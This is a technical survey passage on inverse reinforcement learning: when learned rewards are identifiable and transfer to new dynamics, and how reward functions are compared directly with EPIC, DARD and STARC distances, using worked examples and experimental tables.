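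A reward error that one expert cannot reveal can matter when the dynamics change. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities, with one row per state–action pair and one column per next state, and let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. The reward changes that one expert cannot reveal are then the vectors $(E - \gamma P)v$, which form a subspace $\mathcal U_P$ with one dimension per state. An error in this subspace is harmless under a new transition law only if it also lies in the new law's subspace. The only vectors in all of these subspaces are constants, which add the same amount to every step and so the same total to every policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite their earlier proof that a reward transfers exactly to a full-dimensional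 set of transition laws, one with room for small changes in every direction, if and only if the data identify it up to a constant.

These results assume that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state. Under that assumption, the box problem would not arise, because the learner would know what the expert does when faced with a large blue box and a small red one. Shaping is the ambiguity that remains even with ideal data, and real demonstrations leave more. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that leading maximum-entropy methods overfit to the demonstrations and give little useful guidance in states the demonstrations do not cover.

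### Two experts with the same goal

At the junction, a second demonstration would settle the matter. Someone who turns left before the swap and right after it cannot be pursuing left turns. In general, if two experts share a reward but act under transition laws $P^0$ and $P^1$, then

$$r = \lambda \log \pi^0 + (E - \gamma P^0)v^0 = \lambda \log \pi^1 + (E - \gamma P^1)v^1$$

The policies are known, so the second equality is a system of linear equations in $2|\mathcal S|$ unknowns, where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. The equations can never fix one direction, which corresponds to adding a constant to the reward. They fix all the others exactly when

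$$\operatorname{rank}\left[E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\right] = 2|\mathcal S| - 1$$

Cao and colleagues showed that two environments are typically enough, but their condition involves all possible pairs of value functions, which makes it hard to verify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) introduced the rank condition in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and proved that it is equivalent to Cao's condition. A standard linear algebra routine can check it. In some environments, two experts acting in the same environment are enough if one discounts the future more steeply than the other. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features also makes identification easier, because it leaves fewer unknowns.

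Rolland and colleagues also proved that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant, when part of the state changes regardless of what the agent does, like the weather or the demand for a shop's goods. A bonus for sunny days, for example, adds the same expected amount to every policy, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Such a bonus would matter only if a new agent could influence the variable, as a large trader can move a price that small traders have to accept.

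Many applications therefore do not need full identification. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which the behavior of two experts determines the optimal policy in a particular third environment, even though the reward remains ambiguous.

### A negated reward that fits both experts

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show a weakness of the rank condition with a small example. It has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the learner infers exactly the negative of this reward, which penalizes the state the expert wants to be in.

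Under the first transition law, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. The expert cannot influence the next state and acts at random, so its behavior is consistent with any reward that depends only on the state. Under the second law, the next state is 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to $0.25 + \beta$. A small $\beta$ gives the expert a slight reason to avoid that action. The rank condition requires a rank of 3 here and holds for every $\beta > 0$, so in principle the two experts' behavior identifies the reward.

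Then the dynamics change. State 1 becomes permanent once entered, and in state 0 action 0 means staying and action 1 means moving to state 1. (The formula printed in the paper instead lets the agent leave state 1, which would give a loss of only about 1.1. The law described here reproduces the paper's figure of 4.81.) With $\beta = 0.01$, the optimal policies work out as follows:

| Transition law | Probability of action 0 in state 0, true reward | Probability of action 0 in state 0, negated reward |
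|---|---|---|
| First expert's | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Second expert's | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| New | 0.21 | 0.96 |

Distinguishing 0.498 from 0.502 with any confidence takes about 50,000 observed choices. Under the negated reward, the second expert falls only about 0.0001 short of the optimum, so a learner with a realistic amount of data could easily accept the negated reward.

Under the new law, the mistake causes a large loss. An agent that starts in state 0 and follows the policy for the true reward soon moves to state 1 and obtains a value of about 15.5, including the bonus. If it follows the policy for the negated reward, it stays in state 0 longer and obtains about 5.9. An agent that starts in state 1 loses nothing, because it is stuck there under either policy. The average loss over the two starting states is about 4.81.

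The rank condition is either met or not, so a difference of 0.01 in one transition probability counts the same as any other difference. The example also shows that two environments can look very different without being informative. The first law sends the agent to state 0 about 75% of the time and the second about 25%, yet with $\beta = 0$ they would hide exactly the same errors.

### Principal angles

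Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each law has its subspace of undetectable errors, and an error that is nearly undetectable under both laws must lie close to both subspaces. When two lines cross at a narrow angle, points far from the crossing can be close to both lines, whereas at a wide angle only points near the crossing can. Principal angles generalize this angle to subspaces of any dimension. The first principal angle is always zero here because both subspaces contain the constants. The second, $\theta_2$, is the smallest remaining angle, and it is positive exactly when the rank condition holds.

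Their main theorem concerns a learned reward under which each of the two experts comes within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the optimum. A policy trained on that reward, under any transition law at all, then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for the true reward, where

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma$ depend on the entropy bonus, the size of the environment and the range of possible rewards. In the two-state example with $\beta = 0.01$, $\theta_2$ is about 0.37 degrees, so dividing by the squared sine multiplies the experts' error by nearly 100,000.

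A companion theorem covers learning from a single expert. Its bound on the loss grows with the *largest* principal angle between the old and new transition laws, so a reward learned in one environment still transfers approximately to environments that are close enough. A plausible example is a delivery robot whose wheels have worn slightly.

These bounds give very weak numerical guarantees. For the usual entropy bonus, the constant in the first theorem contains the factors $|\mathcal A|^{2+H}$ and $\exp(2RH/\lambda)$, where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $R$ the largest reward and $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = \lambda = 1$, these two factors alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that the theorem describes the worst case and that they have not shown the constants to be necessary.

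Their experiment supports the qualitative claim. Two experts crossed a grid where wind sometimes pushed one north and the other east. The researchers varied the strength of the wind and gave the learner between 1,000 and a million demonstrations. Stronger wind widened the second principal angle, brought the learned reward closer to the true one, and improved transfer to two new settings, one with a south wind and one with no wind and relabelled actions.

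### Choosing which dynamics to observe

If some environments reveal much more about the reward than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration in each round. This suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's mass or friction is easier than getting another hour of a skilled operator's time.

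The learner first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. From then on, it calculates for each option how strongly the optimal policy there would respond to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, and it requests a demonstration where the response is largest. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss under a new transition law $P$ has, up to constants and logarithms, the bound

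$$\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

Here $d_U$ is the number of dimensions of the reward that the available dynamics can together reveal, $d_\star$ is a related measure that allows for noise in the demonstrations, and $B$ limits the size of the reward's weights. The first term shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the second does not. The quantity $g_\perp(P)$ measures how far good behaviour under $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of the available dynamics reveal, and only a wider choice of dynamics can reduce it.

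Villin and colleagues tested this in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten dynamics, and the researchers then measured its worst loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics. In one kind of set, all ten dynamics differed from each other to a similar degree. In the other, some were near duplicates and others isolated. The table gives losses multiplied by 100:

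| Method | Evenly different dynamics | Unevenly different dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Cycling first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL under one fixed dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert under one fixed dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows are good evidence for the identifiability view. With a single dynamics, the learned reward transferred even worse than a copied policy. Varying the dynamics mattered much more than choosing them cleverly, at least when the options were evenly spread.

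In a second test, with 100 random mazes, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the non-goal squares are worth the same, which a direct walk to a goal would not show.

All of this work used small environments with finitely many states, and the rewards were linear in known features. Villin and colleagues suggest applying the method to the last layer of a neural network, but they haven't tried it. Nobody in this line of work has shown that a robot learning from camera images can use an angle or an information measure to decide which demonstrations to ask for.

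Lazzati and Metelli take another approach in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025). They accept that several rewards will fit the data, and their method selects one that is robust to this ambiguity, according to Villin and colleagues.

### Restricting the reward to states

The other remedy needs only one environment, but it requires an assumption about the reward. In the junction example, the shaped reward was attached to an action. If the learner had been allowed to attach rewards only to places, it could not have represented a reward for turning left.

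Fu and colleagues built this restriction into adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). A classifier, or discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent learns to be mistaken for the expert. The discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert has a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

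Both $g$ and $h$ are neural networks, and $\pi$ is the agent's current policy. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy, using $\log D - \log(1-D)$ as the reward. This reward equals $f - \log\pi$, so the agent in effect maximizes $f$ plus an entropy bonus. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, $D$ is one half everywhere, so $f$ equals the logarithm of the expert's action probability. By the formulas above (with $\lambda = 1$), this logarithm is the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$.

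If $f$ were a single unrestricted network, the learned reward would therefore be the advantage function, which is heavily shaped and rewards the agent for doing what the expert did, as the reward for turning left does. Splitting $f$ into two parts, $g$ and $h$, lets $h$ account for the shaping separately from $g$. In a deterministic environment whose true reward depends only on the state, $g$ converges to the true reward plus a constant and $h$ to the value function plus a constant. The engineer then keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

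The proof requires the dynamics to satisfy a condition that Fu and colleagues call decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and if A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. The condition holds when all states are linked. A robot that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every step violates it, because every move changes the colour of the robot's square, so no black square is linked to a white one. A bonus for black squares then has no effect on behaviour, since the robot spends every other step on black regardless. If the robot could also stand still, it would stay on black to collect the bonus.

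Fu and colleagues tested transfer in three settings. In random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward and led to optimal behaviour under new dynamics. A version whose reward also depended on actions did only marginally better than acting at random. In a small maze, the researchers moved a wall to block the old route, and only the state-only version consistently reached the goal. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. With a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8, and an earlier adversarial method scored about −44. The learned reward therefore transferred, but it produced less than half the score of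 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment stays the same. On the HalfCheetah running task, AIRL scored 1839.8 with an unrestricted reward, about as much as the expert, and 891.9 with a state-only one. The differences on three other tasks were much smaller. The restriction also rules out some goals. The true reward in the Reacher task includes a penalty on motor effort, which depends on the action, so no state-only function can equal it.

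The theory also has a gap. Fu and colleagues state their transfer theorem for dynamics in general, but it fails when outcomes are random, as the first law in the two-state example shows. Either state can lead to both states, so decomposability holds. The true reward and its negative both depend only on the state and both explain the expert perfectly, but they produce very different behaviour under the new law. Rolland and colleagues cite a condition from Cao and colleagues that does work for state-only rewards. When each action's matrix of transition probabilities between states is subtracted from the first action's and the differences are stacked, the resulting matrix must have rank $|\mathcal S| - 1$. This means the agent's actions must make enough difference to where it goes. In the two-state example they make none, so the rank is 0 instead of the required 1.

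### What comparisons identify

Comparisons can in principle reveal more than demonstrations, because the person can judge behaviour that no expert would produce. How much they reveal depends on what the person is judging. The standard Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip, which Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the partial return. They propose that people judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. If every action has one certain outcome, this regret is

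$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the clip and $V^*$ is the highest achievable return from a state. The probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is then the logistic function of $\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)$.

One example compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends just before the car hits the wall. In the second, the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because nothing bad has happened yet, but the second has the lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

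Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons made by regret identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. They also give three situations in which comparisons made by partial return need not do so:

- People make no errors. Their answers then give only the order of the outcomes. Values of 0, 1 and 10 produce the same answers as 0, 1 and 1.5, but an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes beats a certain 1 only in the first case.
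- Episodes can vary in length. A constant added to every step cancels out when two clips are equally long. But if a task costs 1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, adding 2 per step turns the cost into a gain, and the agent will avoid finishing.
- Each clip contains a single step. The answers then hold no information about how heavily to discount later rewards.

The second case shows that adding a constant to the reward is harmless only if the agent cannot influence how long an episode lasts.

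Knox and colleagues also collected human preferences in a grid world. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the partial-return model did, and the rewards learned with it produced policies better aligned with what people wanted. But the regret model assumes that people can recognize optimal behaviour, which is less plausible for tasks they have no expertise in.

The theorem about regret guarantees the right optimal policies only in the environment where people made the comparisons, so it does not guarantee transfer to new dynamics. Shaping a reward by $\Phi$ lowers $V^*(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, and the changes to reward and value cancel in the formula for regret. People who judge by regret would therefore give the same answers for a shaped reward as for the original, so their comparisons leave the same ambiguity as an expert's demonstrations. Shaping does change partial return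 (by $\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}})$ without discounting), so comparisons based on partial return can detect it.

The outcome can be worse if people judge by regret and the engineer still fits the standard formula. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages, so the formula fits these answers perfectly when the learned "reward" is the advantage function. The engineer would then have the same heavily shaped reward that unrestricted AIRL learns, and held-out comparisons would not reveal this.

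### When the model of the person is wrong

Every result so far assumes a formula that connects the reward to what people do. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) argue that any such formula will be wrong to some degree. For example, IRL methods usually assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, but behavioural research suggests that people often do neither. Skalse and Abate consider three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, entropy-regularized optimality, and a model in which people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability. For each model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a demonstrator may depart from it before the inferred reward becomes faulty. They measure the resulting errors with STARC, a distance between rewards.

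The two-state example shows that even a small departure from the assumed model of the expert can lead the learner to the wrong reward. Under the second law with $\beta = 0.01$, the expert should choose action 0 in state 0 about 49.8% of the time. A person with a slight bias toward that action, who chose it 50.2% of the time, would match the negated reward exactly. More data would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward. This happens because the two environments barely separate the two rewards, so widening the angle between environments protects against errors in the model of the person as well as against noise. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to imperfect experts, with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

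One response is to use a better model of people. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which confirmed that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward and found that the errors shrink as the model improves. A more ambitious response is to learn the reward and the model of the person together from the same behaviour, but this creates a new identifiability problem, because someone who perfectly maximizes a reward acts exactly like someone who perfectly minimizes its negative. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that joint learning always admits degenerate solutions of this general kind, and that preferring the simplest combined explanation does not exclude them.

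## The view that rewards should be compared directly

Once a reward model is trained, someone has to judge whether it is good enough to use. The usual test is to train a policy on it and see how the policy behaves. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and argues that it can reject a good reward model or accept a bad one. The paper proposes measuring the distance between the learned reward and a reference reward directly, without training a policy on either.

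### False alarms and false reassurance

The rollout method can make a correct learned reward look wrong when reinforcement learning fails to find the behaviour that the reward favours, and it can miss a wrong reward that happens to produce the right behaviour in the test environment. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as it should, so watching it for longer will not reveal the mistake. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

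Training policies is also slow. For five hand-written rewards on a simple task, Gleave and colleagues estimated that reinforcement learning would take over four hours, while a quick version of their distance compared all the pairs in 17 seconds. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) adds that learning a policy may be too risky in settings such as healthcare or autonomous driving.

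### How EPIC turns two rewards into one number

Subtracting one reward's values from the other's is a poor way to compare them. Doubling a reward changes its values greatly but does not affect the resulting behaviour. Potential shaping also changes the values without changing the optimal policies. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward scaled down almost to zero is very close to its own negative, although the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

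EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is a distance that ignores both scale and shaping. It is a pseudometric, so it can be zero for two rewards with different values. The calculation has two steps. The first replaces each reward with a canonical version that is free of shaping:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\, m(s') - \gamma\,\bar m$$

Here $m(x)$ is the average reward for leaving a state $x$, with the action and the next state drawn independently from fixed distributions. The constant $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over states drawn from the same distribution as the next states. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Every reward for leaving $s$ contains $-\Phi(s)$, so subtracting the average $m(s)$ removes it. Adding $\gamma\, m(s')$ cancels $\gamma\Phi(s')$, because every reward for leaving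 $s'$ contains $-\Phi(s')$. The last term removes any constant that remains. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore have identical canonical versions.

The second step correlates the two canonical rewards over a set of transitions. The weights on these transitions form the coverage distribution. If $\rho$ is the ordinary Pearson correlation, the distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

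The distance between two reward functions is 0 when their canonical rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when one is a negative multiple of the other. Multiplying either reward by a positive constant doesn't change the distance, because it doesn't change the correlation.

In the three-state example, suppose the true rewards for arriving at A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. These rewards depend only on the state the agent arrives in, so the canonical step subtracts a constant from each reward function, and we can compute the correlation from the original numbers.

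| Outcomes covered, with equal weight | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | −1 | 1 |

The same pair of rewards can appear identical, moderately different or exactly opposite, depending on the coverage. A comparison that covers only A and B would show no error, and neither would the rollout method while A is reachable. Covering all three outcomes equally reveals the problem before A becomes unreachable.

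### The bound on regret

The main theorem of Gleave and colleagues connects the distance to regret, the true return lost by following the learned reward's optimal policy instead of the true reward's. Call the true reward $R_A$ and the learned one $R_B$, with optimal policies $\pi_A^*$ and $\pi_B^*$. If $G_{R_A}$ is the return under the true reward, then

$$G_{R_A}(\pi_A^*) - G_{R_A}(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D(R_A,R_B)$$

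The norm $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward under the coverage distribution. $K$ measures how well that distribution covers the transitions the two policies make. It must be large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition with more than $K$ times its probability under the coverage distribution.

The proof goes through four steps, which also explain the number 16:

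1. Put both rewards in canonical form and divide each by its root-mean-square size. The root-mean-square difference between the results is exactly $2D$, so their mean absolute difference is at most $2D$.
2. For a single policy, the returns under these two standardized rewards differ by at most $K/(1-\gamma)$ times that mean difference. The factor $K$ allows for a policy that favours the transitions where the rewards disagree, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the sum of the discount weights.
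3. The learned reward can overrate the policy it selects and underrate the best one, so the gap counts twice. This gives $4KD/(1-\gamma)$.
4. Undoing the standardization multiplies the result by the size of the canonical true reward, which is at most $4\lVert R_A\rVert_2$.

In the three-state example, suppose that A has become unreachable and the agent makes a single move, so the discount factor doesn't matter. With equal coverage, $K$ is 3, because each policy always goes to one state and the coverage includes that state a third of the time. The size of the true reward is $\sqrt{5/3}$, or about 1.29, so the bound is $16 \times 3 \times 1.29 \times 0.5$, or about 31, while the actual regret is 1. If the coverage had included only A and B, no value of $K$ would be large enough, because the agent now goes to C, and the theorem would give no guarantee even though the distance would be zero.

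The bound is much looser in larger environments. With uniform coverage, $K$ can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for 100 states and four actions. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $16K/(1-\gamma)$ is then 64 million. The theorem is more useful as a statement about the limit. The regret shrinks to zero as the distance does, under any dynamics in which the coverage includes the transitions the policies make. Gleave and colleagues prove a similar result for continuous states if the rewards change smoothly. They advise covering plausible transitions broadly and leaving out impossible ones, which only enlarge $K$.

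A large distance, however, does not prove that the learned reward will cause harm. Gleave and colleagues describe an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. Every policy has the same expected return there, so regret is zero even if the learned reward is the negative of the true one. So no distance between rewards can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment.

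### Tests in a maze

Gleave and colleagues first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards. In a small grid, two rewards led to the same route when every move went as intended, so rollouts there could not have separated them, yet EPIC put them 0.27 apart. The routes differ when moves sometimes slip. Under one reward, it is then better to take a detour with a penalty of 1, because squares next to the direct route carry a penalty of 4.

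On a task where an agent moves along a line, EPIC gave a distance below 0.001 between two rewards that differed only by shaping, while two simpler methods gave 0.56 and 0.58. One of these methods correlates the total returns of whole episodes, and the other uses gradient descent to search for the closest equivalent reward.

The more important test was whether the learned rewards transfer to a changed environment. In a simulated maze, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. The researchers learned four rewards in one maze and measured each one's distance from the true reward there. They then trained new policies on each reward, both in that maze and in a second maze with the wall moved, where a policy carried over from the first would run straight into the wall. They averaged returns over nine training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

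| Reward | Distance, random-action coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted directly to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
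| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Leaving aside the last row, rewards with small distances in the original maze had good returns in the changed one. The distances also kept the same order under all three kinds of coverage. But there were only four learned rewards, in two widely separated groups, and within the better group the reward with the larger distance produced the better policy in the changed maze. The distance separated good rewards from bad ones, but this test can't show that it makes finer distinctions. Gleave and colleagues did find that distance and regret moved closely together as the rewards improved during training.

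Fu and colleagues had found that AIRL's state-only reward transferred to a maze with a moved wall. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, however, it failed in both mazes, even though they used the best of five attempts at learning it. The policy trained alongside the reward did well in the original maze, with a return of −5.4, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. The reward was apparently adequate for the transitions the first policy made but wrong for those an untrained policy tries.

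### Errors outside the coverage

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to make their own method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. An agent acting at random rarely reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. With random-action coverage, the method therefore rated Mirage as closer to the true reward than any learned reward, although training on Mirage produced one of the worst policies. The third kind of coverage switched between expert and random actions within an episode. The expert actions often took the agent around the wall, the random ones took it away from the goal, and the measured distance between Mirage and the true reward rose to 0.397.

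Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the agent to a tiny square that did not contain the goal, the distance for the directly fitted reward rose to 0.705, about the same as for state-only AIRL. Mirage had a distance of almost exactly zero.

Coverage had a similar effect on the errors that Tien and colleagues found in their learned rewards, though nobody had designed those errors. They used EPIC to compare rewards trained on noisy labels with rewards trained on perfect ones. The noise-trained rewards were closer to the true reward on the states and actions in the reward's training data, but farther from it on those that occurred during policy training. Only the ordering on the policy-training data matches how well the policies performed.

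This result complicates the advice about coverage. Tien and colleagues note that their training episodes resemble the mixture of expert and random actions that Gleave and colleagues recommend. Distances computed on that mixture exposed the flaw in Mirage but ranked the noise-trained rewards the wrong way round. Distances computed on data from policy training ranked them correctly, but collecting that data requires first training a policy on the learned reward, which a distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

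### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC can also be unreliable for learned rewards because its canonical step draws each next state without regard to the state before it, and so evaluates the reward on transitions between any two states, including impossible ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot that teleports across a room. A hand-written formula gives a sensible value for such a jump, but a neural network's output may be arbitrary because its training data contained nothing like it. EPIC uses that output to compute the canonical reward.

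Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\, m_T(s') - \gamma\, n_T(s,s')$$

Now $m_T(x)$ averages only over next states that the agent could reach from $x$. The last term, $n_T(s,s')$, is the average reward for moving from a state that follows $s$ to a state that follows $s'$. The shaping still cancels, and the second step is the same correlation as before. The last term can still pair states that do not follow one another, but they are close together.

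Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on Reacher and on Bouncing Balls, in which an agent crosses a space full of moving balls. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured with random-action coverage, and the true return of a policy trained on that reward (higher is better).

| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
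|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward, random values on impossible transitions | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to reward values on possible transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to reward values on random pairs of states | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

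The two middle rows are good evidence for the explanation. Both rewards trained good policies, but EPIC rated one far from the true reward and the other very close to it. The main difference was whether training had included the kind of transitions that EPIC evaluates. In Reacher, EPIC also rated the comparison-trained reward closer to the true reward than the one in the third row, although the policy trained on it got less than half the return.

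DARD ordered those two correctly, but its distances were close, at 0.050 and 0.064, while the returns were far apart, at 82.3 and 32.8. In Bouncing Balls, a larger distance of 0.110 went with hardly any loss, so only the order of DARD values within a task is informative. The Bouncing Balls comparison may also make DARD look better than it is, because the researchers chose input features that make a network unreliable on impossible transitions.

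Wulfe and colleagues found that a transition model learned from data worked nearly as well as the simulator. They also report a limitation that affects many robots. When time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, all the transitions that DARD compares have almost the same reward, so the result depends mostly on noise in the reward model.

### STARC and its two-sided bounds

Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD. Skalse and colleagues, including Gleave, set out the properties a distance should have and then constructed a family of distances that have them.

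They consider any switch from a policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that the learned reward $R_2$ rates at least as highly. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the true reward $R_1$, and let $\Delta_1$ be the difference between the best and worst values of $J_1$ that any policy can achieve. A distance $d$ is sound if there is a constant $U$ such that every such switch satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\Delta_1\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

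It is complete if there is a positive constant $L$ such that, for every pair of rewards, at least one such switch satisfies

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \ge L\,\Delta_1\, d(R_1,R_2)$$

Completeness also requires the distance to be zero when neither reward distinguishes between any policies. If a distance is sound, a small value guarantees that following the learned reward loses little true reward. If it is complete, a large value guarantees that some switch to a policy the learned reward rates at least as high would lose a lot. The definitions cover all policies, not only optimal ones, so they capture the error in the three-state example even while A is still reachable. The learned reward rates C at least as high as B, but switching from B to C loses 1 out of an achievable range of 2.

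EPIC is not sound, and Skalse and colleagues prove this for every choice of dynamics. The reason lies in the factor $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ in its regret bound. A reward can be very large while the part of it that the agent can influence is tiny. Changing one number in the three-state example shows the effect. Let A be unreachable from the start, let both rewards give $M$ for arriving there, and cover all three outcomes equally:

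| $M$ | EPIC distance | Share of the achievable range that the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.009 | 100% |

The agent chooses between B and C and always picks the worse one, but the two rewards become almost perfectly correlated because they share a large reward that the agent can never collect. The regret bound still holds, since $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ grows as the distance shrinks, but a distance of 0.009 would probably reassure anyone who saw it. EPIC is also not complete, since it can be positive for two rewards that rank all policies identically under any dynamics.

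Skalse and colleagues call their family Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each one puts the rewards in a canonical form, divides by a norm, and measures the distance between the results. The canonical form removes more than EPIC's does. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Paying 1 in both cases and paying 2 in one case and nothing in the other have the same expected value, so no policy's return depends on which reward is used. STARC treats such rewards as equivalent. One canonical form that does so is

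$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \sum_{x} T(x\mid s,a)\,\big(\gamma V^\pi(x) + R(s,a,x)\big) - V^\pi(s)$$

where $x$ runs over the possible next states and $V^\pi$ is the value function of any fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. The value function serves as the potential that cancels the shaping, and the average over next states removes differences between the outcomes of a single action.

Every STARC metric is sound and complete. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and any other sound and complete distance must agree with it up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the difference between rewards. The proofs assume finitely many states and actions. They don't determine which STARC metric to use, and constant factors can matter a lot in practice.

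Skalse and colleagues measured how well each distance correlated with regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC metric with the same type of norm. A different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873, while one unsuitable combination of norms lowered the correlation for EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

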